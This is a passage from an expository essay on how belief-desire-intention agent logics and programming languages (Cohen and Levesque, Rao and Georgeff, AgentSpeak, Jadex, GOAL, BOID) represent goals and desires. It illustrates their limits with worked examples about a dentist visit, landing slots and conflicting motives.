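3. So φ is true in all her chosen worlds, and she chooses φ.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent chooses everything it believes (BEL φ → CHOOSE φ). For example, if Ana is certain that the tram fare will rise, she chooses that it rise. Rao and Georgeff object that this forces an agent to adopt inevitable facts as goals.

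The definition of an achievement goal excludes some of these facts. Rao and Georgeff give the examples of the earth being round and the sun rising. Ana does not believe that the earth is not round, so its roundness cannot be one of her achievement goals. But on Monday night she believes that the sun is not up and that it will be up later, so sunrise is an achievement goal by this definition, and so is the higher tram fare.

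A similar derivation shows that goals spread to whatever the agent thinks will accompany them. Ana chooses the visit, so she visits the dentist in every chosen world. She believes that if she visits she will be in pain, so this conditional is also true in every chosen world. It follows that every chosen world contains pain, as worlds 1 and 2 do. In general,

*CHOOSE φ ∧ BEL (φ → χ) → CHOOSE χ*.

She is not in pain on Monday evening and knows it, so pain is an achievement goal too. Philosophers and logicians call this the side-effect problem. Most people who go to the dentist expect some pain but do not have it as a goal.

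#### Why the spread stops before intention, and when it does not

Cohen and Levesque claimed that agents in their logic need not intend all the side effects they foresee, because of how the logic defines a persistent goal. Suppose that on Tuesday morning the dentist offers Ana an anaesthetic that would make the visit painless. She now believes that a painless visit is possible, and she revises her chosen worlds so that they contain a visit and no pain. She keeps her goal of visiting the dentist but stops choosing pain, without having felt any and without believing that she never will. A person with a persistent goal of being in pain could not have done this, unless an escape condition applied. So Ana never had that persistent goal, and she did not intend the pain.

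The block therefore works only if Ana changes her mind about the side effect. Suppose nobody mentions an anaesthetic, and her visit to the dentist on Tuesday hurts. Then she chose the pain on Monday, kept choosing it until she felt it, and believed throughout that she would do something that led to it, so on the simplified definition she intended it. Whether Ana intends the pain on Monday thus depends on what the dentist happens to offer on Tuesday, which is hard to accept of a state of mind.

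Rao and Georgeff require more, namely that an agent who intends to go to the dentist be free not to intend the pain, even if she always believes that going will cause it. Creel and colleagues acknowledge that both the original logic and their repaired version still have some of the side-effect problem, and cite the philosopher Francesco Orilia on this point.

The requirement that an intention involve the agent's own action excludes less than one might expect. Meyer and colleagues paraphrase it as the belief that one can *achieve* φ by some action, but the formula requires only that φ be true after the action. Suppose Ana never doubts that the fare will rise, and expects to make tea on Tuesday evening. The fare will be higher after she makes it. Read literally, the simplified definition implies that she intends the fare to rise.

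One way to stop the spread altogether is to stop defining what an agent chooses as whatever is true in all her chosen worlds. Meyer and colleagues describe a logic by Su and colleagues that does this with a different mathematical structure. It lets an agent prefer the visit without preferring the pain, however firm her beliefs. The drawback is that an agent who prefers two things together need not prefer each of them. Ana could prefer having dinner and going to the concert without preferring to go to the concert. Some preferences are like this, since a person may want gin and tonic together but neither on its own. But if Ana's goal is to do both things, a program normally has to be able to infer that going to the concert is part of that goal.

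### Choosing compared with desiring

Creel (2005) argues in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, the thesis that preceded the paper of the same title, that it does not matter whether the logic fits human minds, because its purpose is to specify artificial agents. This is a reasonable defence of the logic as an engineering tool, and Creel cites an industrial robotics application and a system for teamwork among agents that drew on it. But Cohen and Levesque also hoped to approximate human action, and designers who call the operator a desire are comparing their agents with people. The operator differs from ordinary desire in at least four ways.

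*Conflict.* Ana wants both to go out and to stay in on the Friday of the concert, but she does both in none of her belief worlds, and therefore in none of her chosen worlds. If going out is a goal, it is true in every chosen world, so staying in is true in none. Before she decides, she may go out in some chosen worlds and stay home in others, but then neither is a goal, and she has chosen only to do one or the other. Likewise, Bratman's video-game player can choose to hit one of the two targets but cannot have both hits as goals.

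*Degree.* A world is either chosen or not. Suppose that Ana scores each world and chooses the worlds that score highest. She chooses worlds 1 and 2 if a world with a visit scores 10 and a world without one scores 9, and also if the scores are 10 and 0. Now the surgery moves her appointment to an inconvenient time, which takes 3 points off every visit. She would do better to stay away under the first set of scores, by 9 to 7, but should still go under the second, by 7 to 0. A program that stored only the chosen worlds could not distinguish the two cases. Khan and Lespérance, in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, say that most earlier logics of goals do not deal properly with priorities or with how goals change.

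*Wanting what one believes impossible.* If Ana learns that the orchestra has cancelled for good, none of her belief worlds contains the concert, so she can no longer choose it. In fact, because she now believes that she will not hear it, she chooses not to hear it. Her disappointment shows that an ordinary desire can outlast the belief that nothing will satisfy it. Filtering choices by belief has a good practical reason, since an agent should not spend time planning for a concert that will not take place. But if the orchestra then announces a new date, the logic allows Ana to choose the concert again without explaining why she would. The explanation is that she still desires to hear the music, and the model does not represent that desire.

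*Unwanted certainties.* Ana has no desire for a higher tram fare, and she would vote against it if she could. Her "choice" of it is only a belief. If she heard that the council had scrapped the increase, she would stop believing in it, and she would also stop choosing it because no world would be left in which it happens. She would not try to make it happen. In terms of direction of fit, this choice changes to match the world, as a belief does. Her choice to visit the dentist is different, because if she found on Tuesday afternoon that she had not yet been, she would set off.

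A defender of the logic can answer that choosing a world does not mean liking everything in it, just as a person can choose a flat without liking its noisy neighbours. On this reading, CHOOSE φ means only that φ is part of every future the agent is prepared to pursue, and those futures naturally include certainties and side effects. This is the most plausible interpretation of the operator, but it means that the operator no longer represents desire, because a list of everything in the chosen futures does not show which items made Ana choose them.

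### Weak realism

Sadek proposed a looser rule, which Meyer and colleagues call weak realism. The chosen worlds need not all be belief worlds, as long as at least one of them is. (Rao and Georgeff's "strong realism" is a different condition, designed for worlds with branching futures.)

Suppose there is a fifth world in which Ana visits the dentist, feels no pain and pays the old tram fare. She does not believe this will happen, so it is not a belief world. Under weak realism she can still choose worlds 1, 2 and 5 together, because worlds 1 and 2 are belief worlds. She visits the dentist in all three, so the visit remains a goal. Pain and the higher fare are missing from world 5, so neither is a goal any longer, although she is as certain of them as before. Weak realism therefore removes the implication from belief to choice, and the expected side effects of a goal need not be goals themselves.

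What is left is a restriction in the other direction. If Ana believes φ, then φ is true in the chosen world that is also a belief world, so she cannot choose that φ be false:

*BEL φ → ¬CHOOSE ¬φ*

She still cannot choose to hear a concert that she is sure will not take place. Nor can she choose a visit without pain, because her chosen worlds must be belief worlds, and none of those contains a painless visit. Yet most patients would say they wanted the tooth filled without pain. The logic can avoid giving her the goal of being in pain, but it cannot represent that she would rather avoid the pain while choosing to go.

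Weak realism also doesn't represent degrees of desire, and it still rules out conflicting goals, because no chosen world can both contain and lack a night at the concert. An agent's goals still include their logical consequences, though not those that the agent merely believes follow. If Ana chooses to go to the dentist by tram, she also chooses to go to the dentist, which is harmless. But she also chooses that it either rain or not rain, because that is true in every possible world.

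### One heading for goals and desires

Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings treated goals and desires together in their influential 1995 survey of research on intelligent agents. The relevant section, which had appeared online as *Pro-attitudes* (1994), has the full heading "Pro-attitudes: Goals and Desires". Its first sentence describes an obvious way to develop "a logic of goals or desires" with possible worlds, but the rest discusses only goals. Wooldridge and Jennings use the dentist example to criticise the approach and mention several researchers' attempts to fix it, but they do not ask whether a logic that suits goals also suits desires.

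Their description of the approach suggests that it does not. They write that each accessible world is one way the world might be if the agent's goals were realised. Suppose a designer treats everything Ana wants on Friday evening as a goal. She cannot spend the same evening both at the concert and at home in any possible world, so she has no accessible worlds. A statement counts as a goal if no accessible world makes it false. Since Ana has no accessible worlds, every statement would count as one of her goals, including that the concert hall burn down.

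## Rao and Georgeff: from payoffs to yes-or-no desires

Cohen and Levesque's logic starts after an agent has chosen what to pursue. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff started earlier, with the probabilities and payoffs that a decision theorist would use to make the choice. In their 1995 paper, they turned a decision tree into three sets of possible worlds, one each for an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. To build a logic on this model, they replaced the numbers attached to desires with a distinction between what the agent desires and what it does not.

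### From a decision tree to possible worlds

A decision tree is a diagram of choices and their possible outcomes. The agent chooses at decision nodes, the environment determines what happens at chance nodes, and each branch ends in a payoff.

Suppose an air traffic system has to decide, before it knows what the wind will be, whether an arriving aircraft keeps its landing slot or takes a later one. In this invented example, keeping the slot has a payoff of 10 if the wind is good and 0 if it is bad. Taking a later slot has a payoff of 6 in either wind. The probability of good wind is 0.7.

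The transformation removes the chance nodes:

1. Take a state that a chance node can produce, such as good wind.
2. Copy the tree without that chance node, and connect the choice before it directly to whatever follows in that state. In the good-wind copy, keeping the slot leads straight to a payoff of 10.
3. Do the same for every other state, and continue until no copy contains a chance node.
4. Give each copy the probability of the states that produced it.

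Each copy is now a possible world that contains only the agent's choices and their payoffs:

| World | Probability | Payoff for keeping the slot | Payoff for a later slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good wind | 0.7 | 10 | 6 |
| Bad wind | 0.3 | 0 | 6 |

The wind appears twice in the original tree, once after each choice. If the algorithm treated these as unrelated chance nodes, it would produce four worlds, including one in which the wind is good if the aircraft keeps its slot and bad if it does not. Rao and Georgeff avoid such worlds in their 1991 conference paper, *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, by splitting the tree by state instead of by node.

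The probabilities then go into the belief relation and the payoffs into the desire relation. Both relations lead to the same worlds, although a designer could delete paths with a payoff of zero from the desire worlds. These worlds branch, unlike Cohen and Levesque's, which are single lines of events, so the good-wind world contains one path on which the aircraft keeps its slot and another on which it does not.

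Finally, the agent applies a decision rule and retains only the best course of action in each world. These pruned worlds represent its intentions. If the rule is to maximise expected payoff, the system compares

keeping the slot: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

a later slot: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 6

and forms the intention to keep the slot.

An agent's choice depends on its decision rule as well as the payoffs. In the 1991 deliberation paper, a politician called Phil is sure to keep his seat in the House of Representatives but could run for the Senate instead. He can commission an opinion poll before deciding. Rao and Georgeff give a Senate win a payoff of 300, the House seat 200 and a Senate defeat 100. An agent that uses the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case, stands for the House. An agent that maximises expected payoff commissions the poll and runs for the Senate only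 if a majority approves. With these payoffs, running has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of winning is above one half. In the landing example, maximin would choose the later slot, whose worst case is 6.

Phil could also retire, but he does not take that option seriously. This option appears in his belief worlds but not in the worlds to which he assigns payoffs, which the 1991 paper calls goal-accessible. In that version, the agent first decides which options are worth pursuing and then assigns payoffs to them. The 1995 version assigns payoffs to every path in the tree and calls the resulting worlds desire-accessible.

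### Reducing payoffs to 0 or 1

Rao and Georgeff move beyond the numerical model for two reasons. An agent may lack good estimates of probabilities and payoffs, and the model does not cover how the agent stays committed to earlier decisions as circumstances change. They therefore reduce probabilities and payoffs to 0 or 1, so that an agent either believes a proposition or does not, and either desires it or does not.

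They do not specify how large a payoff must be to count as 1. The simplest reading is that any payoff above zero counts, which fits their remark about deleting paths that pay nothing. The landing example then becomes:

| World | Does the agent think it possible? | Keeping the slot | A later slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good wind | Yes | Desired | Desired |
| Bad wind | Yes | Not desired | Desired |

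This table doesn't show that keeping the slot is better. Counting the worlds in which the agent desires each option would favor the later slot, two to one. The logic's own definition of desire gives the same result. An agent desires something if and only if it is true in all the desire-accessible worlds. The later slot is an option in both worlds, and keeping the original slot is an option in only one, so the agent desires to have the later slot as an option but not the original one.

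If the probability of good wind were 0.5, keeping the slot would have an expected payoff of 5, so the later slot, at 6, would be better. The reduced table would be the same, because both winds would still be possible. Any rule that uses only this table would therefore give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one.

The outcome also depends on where the payoff scale has its zero, which an agent's preferences do not determine. Adding 1 to all four payoffs raises the expected values to 8 and 7, so keeping the slot is still the better choice. But every payoff is now above zero, so the agent desires both slots in both worlds and the count is tied. Phil's payoffs are also all positive, so after the reduction he would desire running for the Senate and losing just as he desires running and winning.

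Rao and Georgeff do not propose counting worlds, and they have a good answer to part of this problem. In the deliberation paper, they suggest that an agent could use possible worlds to reason about its attitudes, switch to a decision tree to deliberate, and then return to possible worlds to reason about the resulting intentions. Such a system would calculate 7 and 6 before discarding the numbers, and store the correct intention. The problem returns if the plan fails or the forecast changes and the system has to deliberate again with only the reduced desires.

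#### Do the reasons require yes-or-no desires?

Payoff estimates are often missing, but that doesn't justify reducing payoffs to yes-or-no desires. A controller who cannot say whether a slot is worth 10 or 12 may still be sure that landing on time is better than landing late. The reduction removes this ranking along with the numbers.

Rao and Georgeff's argument from commitment follows Bratman's. They want a system to store its chosen course of action as an intention and to reconsider it only at significant moments.

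They describe three strategies for doing so. Suppose the system intends to land an aircraft in its original slot:

- A *blindly committed* system disregards any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with this intention, and gives it up only when it believes the aircraft has landed.
- A *single-minded* system also gives it up if it comes to believe that the aircraft can no longer make the slot.
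- An *open-minded* system responds to changes in its desires too, and gives up the intention if it no longer desires the landing.

All three are strategies for keeping intentions. Rao and Georgeff argue that an agent has no direct control over its beliefs and desires, so it cannot adopt a commitment strategy for them. Their argument shows why a system should store intentions separately, but not why its desires should lack degrees.

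Yes-or-no desires make open-minded commitment easier to define, because the agent drops an intention exactly when the matching desire disappears. If desires had degrees, a designer would have to decide how weak a desire must become before the agent drops the intention. But the yes-or-no rule can make an agent keep an intention when a better option is available. If a closed gate cuts the payoff of the original slot from 10 to 1, the system still desires that slot and so keeps its intention, even though the later slot has a payoff of 6.

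### Conflicting desires and consistent axioms

In the footnote mentioned earlier, Rao and Georgeff distinguish desires from goals on the ground that desires may be incompatible with each other. On the next page, they adopt two standard axioms of modal logic for desires:

- **D:** an agent that desires φ does not also desire that φ be false.
- **K:** an agent that desires φ, and desires that χ be true if φ is, also desires χ.

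They add a rule, called necessitation, that the agent desires everything the logic can prove. Together, these principles exclude the paper's own example, in which a system is asked to land flight QF001 at 19:00 and flight QF003 at 19:01. Suppose that the rules on spacing between aircraft make this impossible, and that the logic includes those rules as laws:

1. The system desires that QF001 land at 19:00 and that QF003 land at 19:01.
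2. By necessitation, it desires that if QF001 lands at 19:00, then QF003 does not land at 19:01.
3. By K, it desires that QF003 not land at 19:01.
4. By D, it cannot desire both this and that QF003 land at 19:01.

So the footnote allows the two desires and the axioms forbid them.

Branching time partly solves this problem. The same world can contain one path on which QF001 lands at 19:00 and another on which QF003 lands at 19:01, so the system can consistently desire *to have the option* of each landing. This is how it could desire both slots in the good-wind world. But wanting an option is weaker than wanting the outcome. Ana can want to be able to stay in this Friday without wanting to do so. If the logic represented her desires only as options, it could not distinguish that attitude from her actual wish to spend the evening on the sofa.

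#### GOAL and DES

The consistency requirement makes more sense in the earlier logic paper, *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*. There Rao and Georgeff use an operator called GOAL and describe goals as "chosen desires of the agent that are consistent". They acknowledge that desires in general may conflict. They also require an agent to believe it can achieve its goals, and call this one of the properties that distinguish goals from desires.

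In later work, the operator DES replaced GOAL. The 1995 paper states its axioms in words, and the sentence that adopts D and K is almost identical to the one from 1991, except that "desires" replaces "goals". In 1991, belief in achievability helped to distinguish goals from desires, while in 1995 it is an optional condition on desires themselves. The name of the attitude changed more than its logic did, so in the terminology used here, DES represents goals.

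In the 1991 logic, a condition called strong realism links goals to beliefs. For every world the agent believes possible, there must be a goal-accessible world that is a copy of it with some branches removed. If one of Ana's goals is to have the option of visiting the dentist, every world she believes possible must contain a branch on which she goes. This prevents her from pursuing what she thinks is impossible.

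The condition does not work in reverse, so Ana may also have goal worlds that match none of her belief worlds. Rao and Georgeff use this to deal with Cohen and Levesque's problem of side effects. Ana believes that a filling always hurts, but one of her goal worlds can contain a filling and no pain. Since a goal must be true in all her goal worlds, pain is not one of her goals. The 1995 paper treats strong realism as one of several possible conditions and lets designers choose among twelve BDI systems, because different applications need different kinds of agent.

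### From the logic to a working interpreter

The abstract program in the 1995 paper stores beliefs, desires and intentions in separate data structures and checks every change to them for compatibility. Rao and Georgeff warn that this program is an idealisation, because no computer could carry out all the proofs it requires.

Their practical version is a simplified form of the Procedural Reasoning System, one of the first BDI systems. It stores beliefs as simple facts about the present and each intention as a stack of plans, with the plan for a subgoal on top of the plan that needed it. The paper describes no corresponding structure for desires. The nearest equivalent is the event that triggers a plan. *Jadex*, an introduction to a later system of that name, explains that interpreters of this type treat goals as a consistent set of concrete desires that the agent can achieve together. With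 this assumption, the program doesn't need a complex stage for deciding between goals.

Yes-or-no desires don't rank options, so designers have to put priorities elsewhere. In OASIS, an air traffic management system under trial at Sydney airport in 1995, priorities entered when agents chose their intentions and when programmers wrote the plans. The system had one agent for each arriving aircraft and ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once. An aircraft agent desires any flight path whose calculated arrival time equals the assigned one. Among those paths, it intends the ones that are best for fuel consumption, aircraft performance and so on. In the running system, programmers had already done part of this selection by writing plans only for the most fuel-efficient trajectories.

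Another agent in OASIS, the sequencer, used a cost function to decide the order of arrivals. It then committed to that order single-mindedly, so a shift in the wind did not make it recalculate as long as the next aircraft could still land on time. OASIS therefore had graded priorities, but only in the cost function and the programmers' choice of plans. An aircraft agent could not have compared fuel with punctuality, because it had no plans for burning more fuel.

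### AgentSpeak: desires as passing events

AgentSpeak is a programming language that grew out of this work. As Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, describe it, a plan in this family of languages has the form

*e : ψ ← P*,

which tells the agent to respond to event *e* by running program *P*, provided that it believes ψ. A goal is one type of event. If Ana's assistant program receives the goal event "get to the hall" and believes that the trams are running, it can run the steps for taking the tram. Nothing in the rule records how much anyone wants to get there.

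Pokahr, Braubach and Lamersdorf criticise this design in *A Goal Deliberation Strategy for BDI Agent Systems*. Agents in AgentSpeak, and in the later platforms JACK and Jason, represent a goal only while processing it, so they cannot easily set it aside for later. The architecture also does not prevent an agent from pursuing two conflicting goals at once. Developers have to prevent such conflicts themselves in each application, which Pokahr and colleagues consider error-prone.

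Sardina and Padgham identify a related weakness. An AgentSpeak agent may drop a whole intention when it cannot carry out the next step. In their example, a thirsty agent goes to a shop for a can of soda and finds that the soda has sold out, though there is bottled water on the shelf. An AgentSpeak agent might irrationally give up on quenching its thirst. An agent written in CAN or CANPLAN, two related languages, might make the opposite mistake and wait indefinitely for more soda.

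Their own language, CANPLAN2, makes the agent give up the soda and buy the water. It represents a lasting goal by a condition for success, an event that triggers suitable plans, and a condition for failure. The agent tries another plan if one is available and stops once either condition is true. A programmer could give Ana's assistant the goal of a pleasant evening, with plans for the concert and for staying in. If the hall cancelled, the program would switch to the plan for staying in. But it would treat staying in only as another means to a pleasant evening, whereas Ana wants to stay in for its own sake.

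CANPLAN2 also has a library of rules by which an agent can adopt goals without being asked. A robot that believes it is not busy and the room is dirty will consider adopting the goal of a clean room. Sardina and Padgham note that other researchers call such rules "desires". In this sense, a desire is a goal that depends on a belief. The rule determines when the robot considers cleaning, but does not make it want to clean a very dirty room more than a slightly dusty one.

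### Jadex: desires as options

Jadex, a BDI system for the Java programming language, stores goals as lasting objects. Its guide describes goals as an agent's "concrete, momentary desires". Unlike in most systems, the goals an agent adopts need not all be consistent. Each adopted goal is in one of three states. An *active* goal is one the agent is pursuing. An *option* is one the agent is not pursuing, for example because it conflicts with an active goal. A *suspended* goal must wait because it does not fit the current situation.

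This is closer to the philosophers' distinction than a single goal set is. On Friday evening the concert would be active and staying in would be an option. Both would remain in what the guide calls the agent's desire structure, but only the active goals would meet the consistency requirement.

Pokahr and colleagues settle conflicts between goals with Easy Deliberation. A developer can limit how many goals of one type are active at once, and can declare that one goal inhibits another. When a new option appears, the agent activates it only if no active goal inhibits it and the limit has not been reached. It then turns any active goals that the new one inhibits back into options. When an active goal ends, the agent checks whether any options it held back can now become active. If the hall cancelled Ana's concert, a Jadex agent would drop the goal of going, find that no active goal still inhibited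 staying in, and activate the goal of staying in.

Pokahr and colleagues illustrate the method with a cleaning robot. The robot looks for waste and takes it to a bin by day, patrols at night, and always has to keep its battery charged. Recharging inhibits all the other goals. Cleaning up a known piece of waste inhibits the search for more, and only one cleaning goal can be active at a time. The goal of cleaning up a nearer piece inhibits the goal of cleaning up one farther away.

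These links give the robot priorities without degrees. They can depend on numbers in its beliefs, such as distances, but each link is either present or absent. They also compare goals only in pairs. Suppose goal A is worth 5 and conflicts with goals B and C, which are worth 4 each and do not conflict with each other. If the developer makes the more valuable goal in each conflicting pair inhibit the other, A will block both B and C, although achieving both would be worth 8.

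Comparing goals in pairs is fast. In an artificial test that checked every goal against every other, deliberation time grew with the square of the number of goals. With more than 100 goals, the agent spent 90 percent of its time deciding which ones to pursue, but deliberation still took less than 100 milliseconds with 500 goals. The goals never conflicted, so the test measured how long the checks took and not the quality of the decisions. *Class EasyDeliberationStrategy*, a page of Jadex's technical documentation, shows that the code stores the result as a map from each goal to the set of goals that inhibit it.

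### GOAL: conflicting goals in one database

GOAL is also the name of a programming language, distinct from Rao and Georgeff's operator. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues designed the language in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* because earlier languages represented goals mainly as things to do. They wanted programs to represent goals as states to bring about, as the logics of agency did.

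A GOAL agent has one database of beliefs and another of goals, both made up of logical sentences. A goal must not contradict itself, and the agent must not already believe it. If Ana comes to believe that she is at the concert, being there is no longer one of her goals.

Two goals may contradict each other, however. De Boer and colleagues give the example of an agent that has one goal of being at home and another of being at the movies. Since these are goals for the future, the agent might achieve one after the other. But the language also allows an agent to have both goals when it cannot achieve them together.

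In a logic of accessible worlds, conflicting goals would make every statement a goal. GOAL avoids this because a goal is a sentence in a database, not something true in every accessible world. The agent draws conclusions from each goal separately. If its goal is to have dinner and hear the concert, it also has the goal of hearing the concert, unless it believes it has already done so. But an agent with separate goals of being at home and being at the movies need not have the impossible goal of being in both places at once.

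The language therefore drops part of what K requires of goals, along with a version of D that would rule out conflicts between separate goals. De Boer and colleagues find this acceptable because people do not treat all their aims as parts of one large aim. The goal database is still a set in which each sentence is either present or absent, with no weights or order. Ana's database would contain the concert and the evening at home on equal terms. A program meant to prefer the concert would need some other instruction.

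### Definitions of desire in 2025

The October 2025 survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* includes preferences and values in its definition of desires and allows desires to conflict. This is close to the 1995 footnote. But the survey's summary of Rao and Georgeff's logic uses the phrase "goals (desires)", and the survey later describes two systems as receiving "attainable desires – i.e., goals" from people.

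The survey also found little research on learning or representing desires. Its text counts six works on the subject, although the accompanying table lists fifteen, many of which deal with desires only implicitly. By comparison, it found 62 works on planning. It found no works that use machine learning to generate an agent's options from its beliefs and intentions, the step before deliberation in the 1995 interpreter.

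Ten of the fifteen systems in the table use large language models. Some represent desires as text and others as vectors, which are lists of numbers inside a neural network. These numbers encode what a desire is about, along with much else, but no single number represents the desire's strength, so they are not payoffs. The survey suggests that a program could detect conflicts quickly by measuring the distance between two vectors. This might work as a first check, but distance mainly reflects how similar two contents are. "Keep the slot" and "give up the slot" may lie close together because they are about the same thing, even though no agent can do both.

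Two other systems in the table use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. These rewards could represent how much better one outcome is than another. The survey proposes ranking *intentions* by expected reward, which would bring something like the payoffs back into a BDI agent, but only after the agent had filtered its desires.

*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, November 2025) separates desires from goals more carefully. It provides a formal vocabulary that different programs can use to exchange data about an agent's mental states. The team began with eighteen questions that people should be able to answer using the vocabulary, including which beliefs motivated a desire, which desire an intention fulfils, and which goal an intention or plan aims at. With those answers, an agent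 would know why it had taken an action such as buying a ticket.

None of the eighteen questions is about how strong a desire is or which of two desires the agent prefers. Zuppiroli and colleagues mention decision trees with probabilities and payoffs, but only when they review earlier research. Their vocabulary can record when a desire began and ended. A program could use this to show that Ana had wanted to hear the concert since Monday, which would capture something of what Burdman calls persistence. The dates would not show whether she wanted to hear it more than she wanted to stay in.

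In agents based on language models, desires often come from someone else. *Contemporary Agent Technology* proposes that a language model can help formulate and prioritise desires by turning a person's vague orders into concrete goals. It also describes ChatBDI, which combines language models with a BDI framework built on Jason. A traveller might tell such an agent to get her to the airport on time, and cheaply if possible. The model could turn this into two goals and put punctuality first, but the agent could not work out from the order alone how much extra she would pay to arrive ten minutes earlier.

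*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* adds that goals may come from users, alerts or policies, and counts constraints such as budgets and safety limits as desires. A constraint rules out some plans but does not help the agent choose among the rest. If the traveller's budget is 50 euros, the agent will reject a taxi at 51 euros just as it would one at 500, even if she would gladly pay the extra euro to catch her flight.

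## Agents that derive their goals from desires

When a traveller gives an agent its goals directly, the designer does not have to specify where goals come from. Dignum and colleagues wanted agents that work out their own goals, and argued that a model of such an agent has to represent both desires and goals. A model with only goals leaves out how the agent decides which of its motives to follow. If a model has only desires, it usually makes them consistent, which in effect turns them into goals. Dignum and colleagues find this in a book by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who first says that desires can exclude each other but later gives them axioms under which they cannot.

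No simple axiom leads from desires to intentions either. People may intend to work through a weekend they would rather have free, or want to insult their boss but not intend to do it.

The case for representing both desires and goals is stronger when agents deal with each other, because desires then compete with outside motives such as obligations and norms. Dignum and colleagues distinguish these two motives. An agent usually has an obligation to a particular other agent and incurs a penalty if it fails to meet it, while a norm is a lasting rule of a group. If a model contained only the resulting goals, nobody could tell which motive had prevailed or which others it had overridden.

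In their example, a program has to buy a book as cheaply as possible and ends up committed to three sellers: Amazon at $40, an eBay auction at $35 and a broker called El Cheapo at $28. Its owner needs one copy and can spend at most $50. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10, failing to pay on eBay damages the owner's public reputation, and letting the broker down causes a little trouble. With the cancellation fee, the total costs are:

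- Amazon: $40
- eBay: $35 + $10 = $45
- El Cheapo: $28 + $10 = $38

The desire to save money therefore favours El Cheapo. The penalties for breaking obligations favour paying Amazon, and a norm that public commitments come first favours paying eBay.

Dignum and colleagues suggest going with the choice that any two of the three motives support, but here a different seller comes first under each motive. Comparing the sellers in pairs may not settle the choice. Suppose the ranking is El Cheapo, Amazon, eBay by desires; Amazon, eBay, El Cheapo by obligations; and eBay, El Cheapo, Amazon by norms. Then El Cheapo ranks above Amazon in two of the three rankings, Amazon ranks above eBay in two, and eBay ranks above El Cheapo in two, so no seller beats both of the others. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions,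 one of which is that no single ranking decides everything. Dignum and colleagues cite later work showing that the same problem arises when one agent combines several rankings of its own.

A designer can drop that condition and always give one kind of motive priority. Dignum and colleagues call an agent dutiful if obligations come first, social if norms do, and hedonistic if desires do. Such an agent needs no sophisticated reasoning, but it ignores differences between situations. A dutiful agent would pay Amazon however cheap the other sellers were, as long as the penalties stayed the same.

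The designer could instead weigh all the motives on one scale, so that a strong desire can outweigh a minor obligation. Dignum and colleagues object that the weights would be the same in every situation, even though $10 matters less to someone as her income rises. This is a good objection to fixed weights but not to utility in general, since a utility function can give each extra $10 less value than the last.

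### BOID: rules in order of priority

Suppose Ana wants to attend a conference and also wants to save money, but believes the trip would cost too much for her to do both. A program that plans for her has to turn these desires into goals.

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, describe an agent with separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component contains rules of the form "if *a*, then *w*", and every rule has a priority. The agent starts with its observations and builds a set of sentences called an extension:

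1. It finds the applicable rules. A rule is applicable if the extension contains *a* and does not contain the negation of *w*.
2. It applies the rule with the highest priority, and adds *w* and whatever follows logically from the enlarged set.
3. It repeats these steps until no rule adds anything new, and passes the extension to a planner.

Ana's program has a belief rule that she cannot both attend and save, a desire rule for attending, and a desire rule for saving. If the rule for attending has the higher priority, the program adds that she attends and infers that she does not save. The rule for saving then no longer applies. If the rule for saving has the higher priority, the program concludes that she saves and does not attend.

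The order of the components determines the agent's type. Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, because the others permit wishful thinking. In one of their examples, an agent wants a long holiday but cannot get time off work. If beliefs come first, the agent concludes that it will have no holiday. If desires come first, its extension contains both the holiday and the belief that it cannot get time off.

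An agent is *social* if its obligations come before its desires and *selfish* if its desires come first. It is *stable* if its existing intentions come before both and *open-minded* if they come last. Suppose Ana has promised her sister to save money, and her desire to attend ranks above her desire to save. The program then reaches these conclusions:

| Order after beliefs | Type | If Ana has no plans yet | If Ana already intends to attend |
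|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations, desires, intentions | Social, open-minded | Save | Save |
| Desires, obligations, intentions | Selfish, open-minded | Attend | Attend |
| Intentions, obligations, desires | Social, stable | Save | Attend |
| Intentions, desires, obligations | Selfish, stable | Attend | Attend |

The agent returns to its beliefs after each step because the consequences of one decision can affect the next. Broersen and colleagues illustrate this with Al, who has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris. If Al decides not to do Bob's task, he must tell Bob. The task may be trivial, but if Al says nothing, Bob may come to see him as unreliable, which is more serious. Al should therefore work out everything that would follow from each choice before he commits to one. In a second version of BOID, rules can have equal priority, and the agent builds several complete extensions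 and selects one. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to select it, including at random, and say that all have drawbacks.

The output does not include the priorities. An extension is a consistent set of beliefs and things to pursue, and each sentence is either in it or out of it. Broersen and colleagues say that a desire to go to the dentist may lead to the belief that pain will result, but not to a desire for pain. To preserve this distinction between belief and desire, a program would have to record which component added each sentence.

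The rule for the losing desire does remain in its component. If the organisers offer Ana a free place, the program can drop its belief that she cannot do both, and both desire rules will apply. But the priorities have no degrees, so as long as the program believes that Ana cannot do both, it will treat a trip that costs 300 euros the same as one that costs 3,000.

### Comparing sets of desires

BOID settles conflicts one rule at a time. *Goal Generation with Relevant and Trusted Beliefs* (da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, 2008) presents a framework that instead compares whole sets of desires. The framework gives degrees to beliefs and desires, but its steps are easier to follow if each belief or desire is either present or absent.

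The inputs are the agent's beliefs and a set of rules for adopting desires. One rule might give Ana the desire to attend if the conference is in her field and the organisers have invited her. Rules can also depend on other desires, or have no conditions. When a belief changes, the program recalculates the desires that depend on it, then any desires that depend on those, and so on until no more desires change. If the organisers withdrew the invitation, Ana's desire to attend would disappear, along with any desire that depended only on it.

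Some conditions in a rule can matter more than others. Someone may want a house that has a garden, is near the town centre and is not close to an airport. If the garden matters most to her, she may still want to buy a house that has one even though it is close to an airport.

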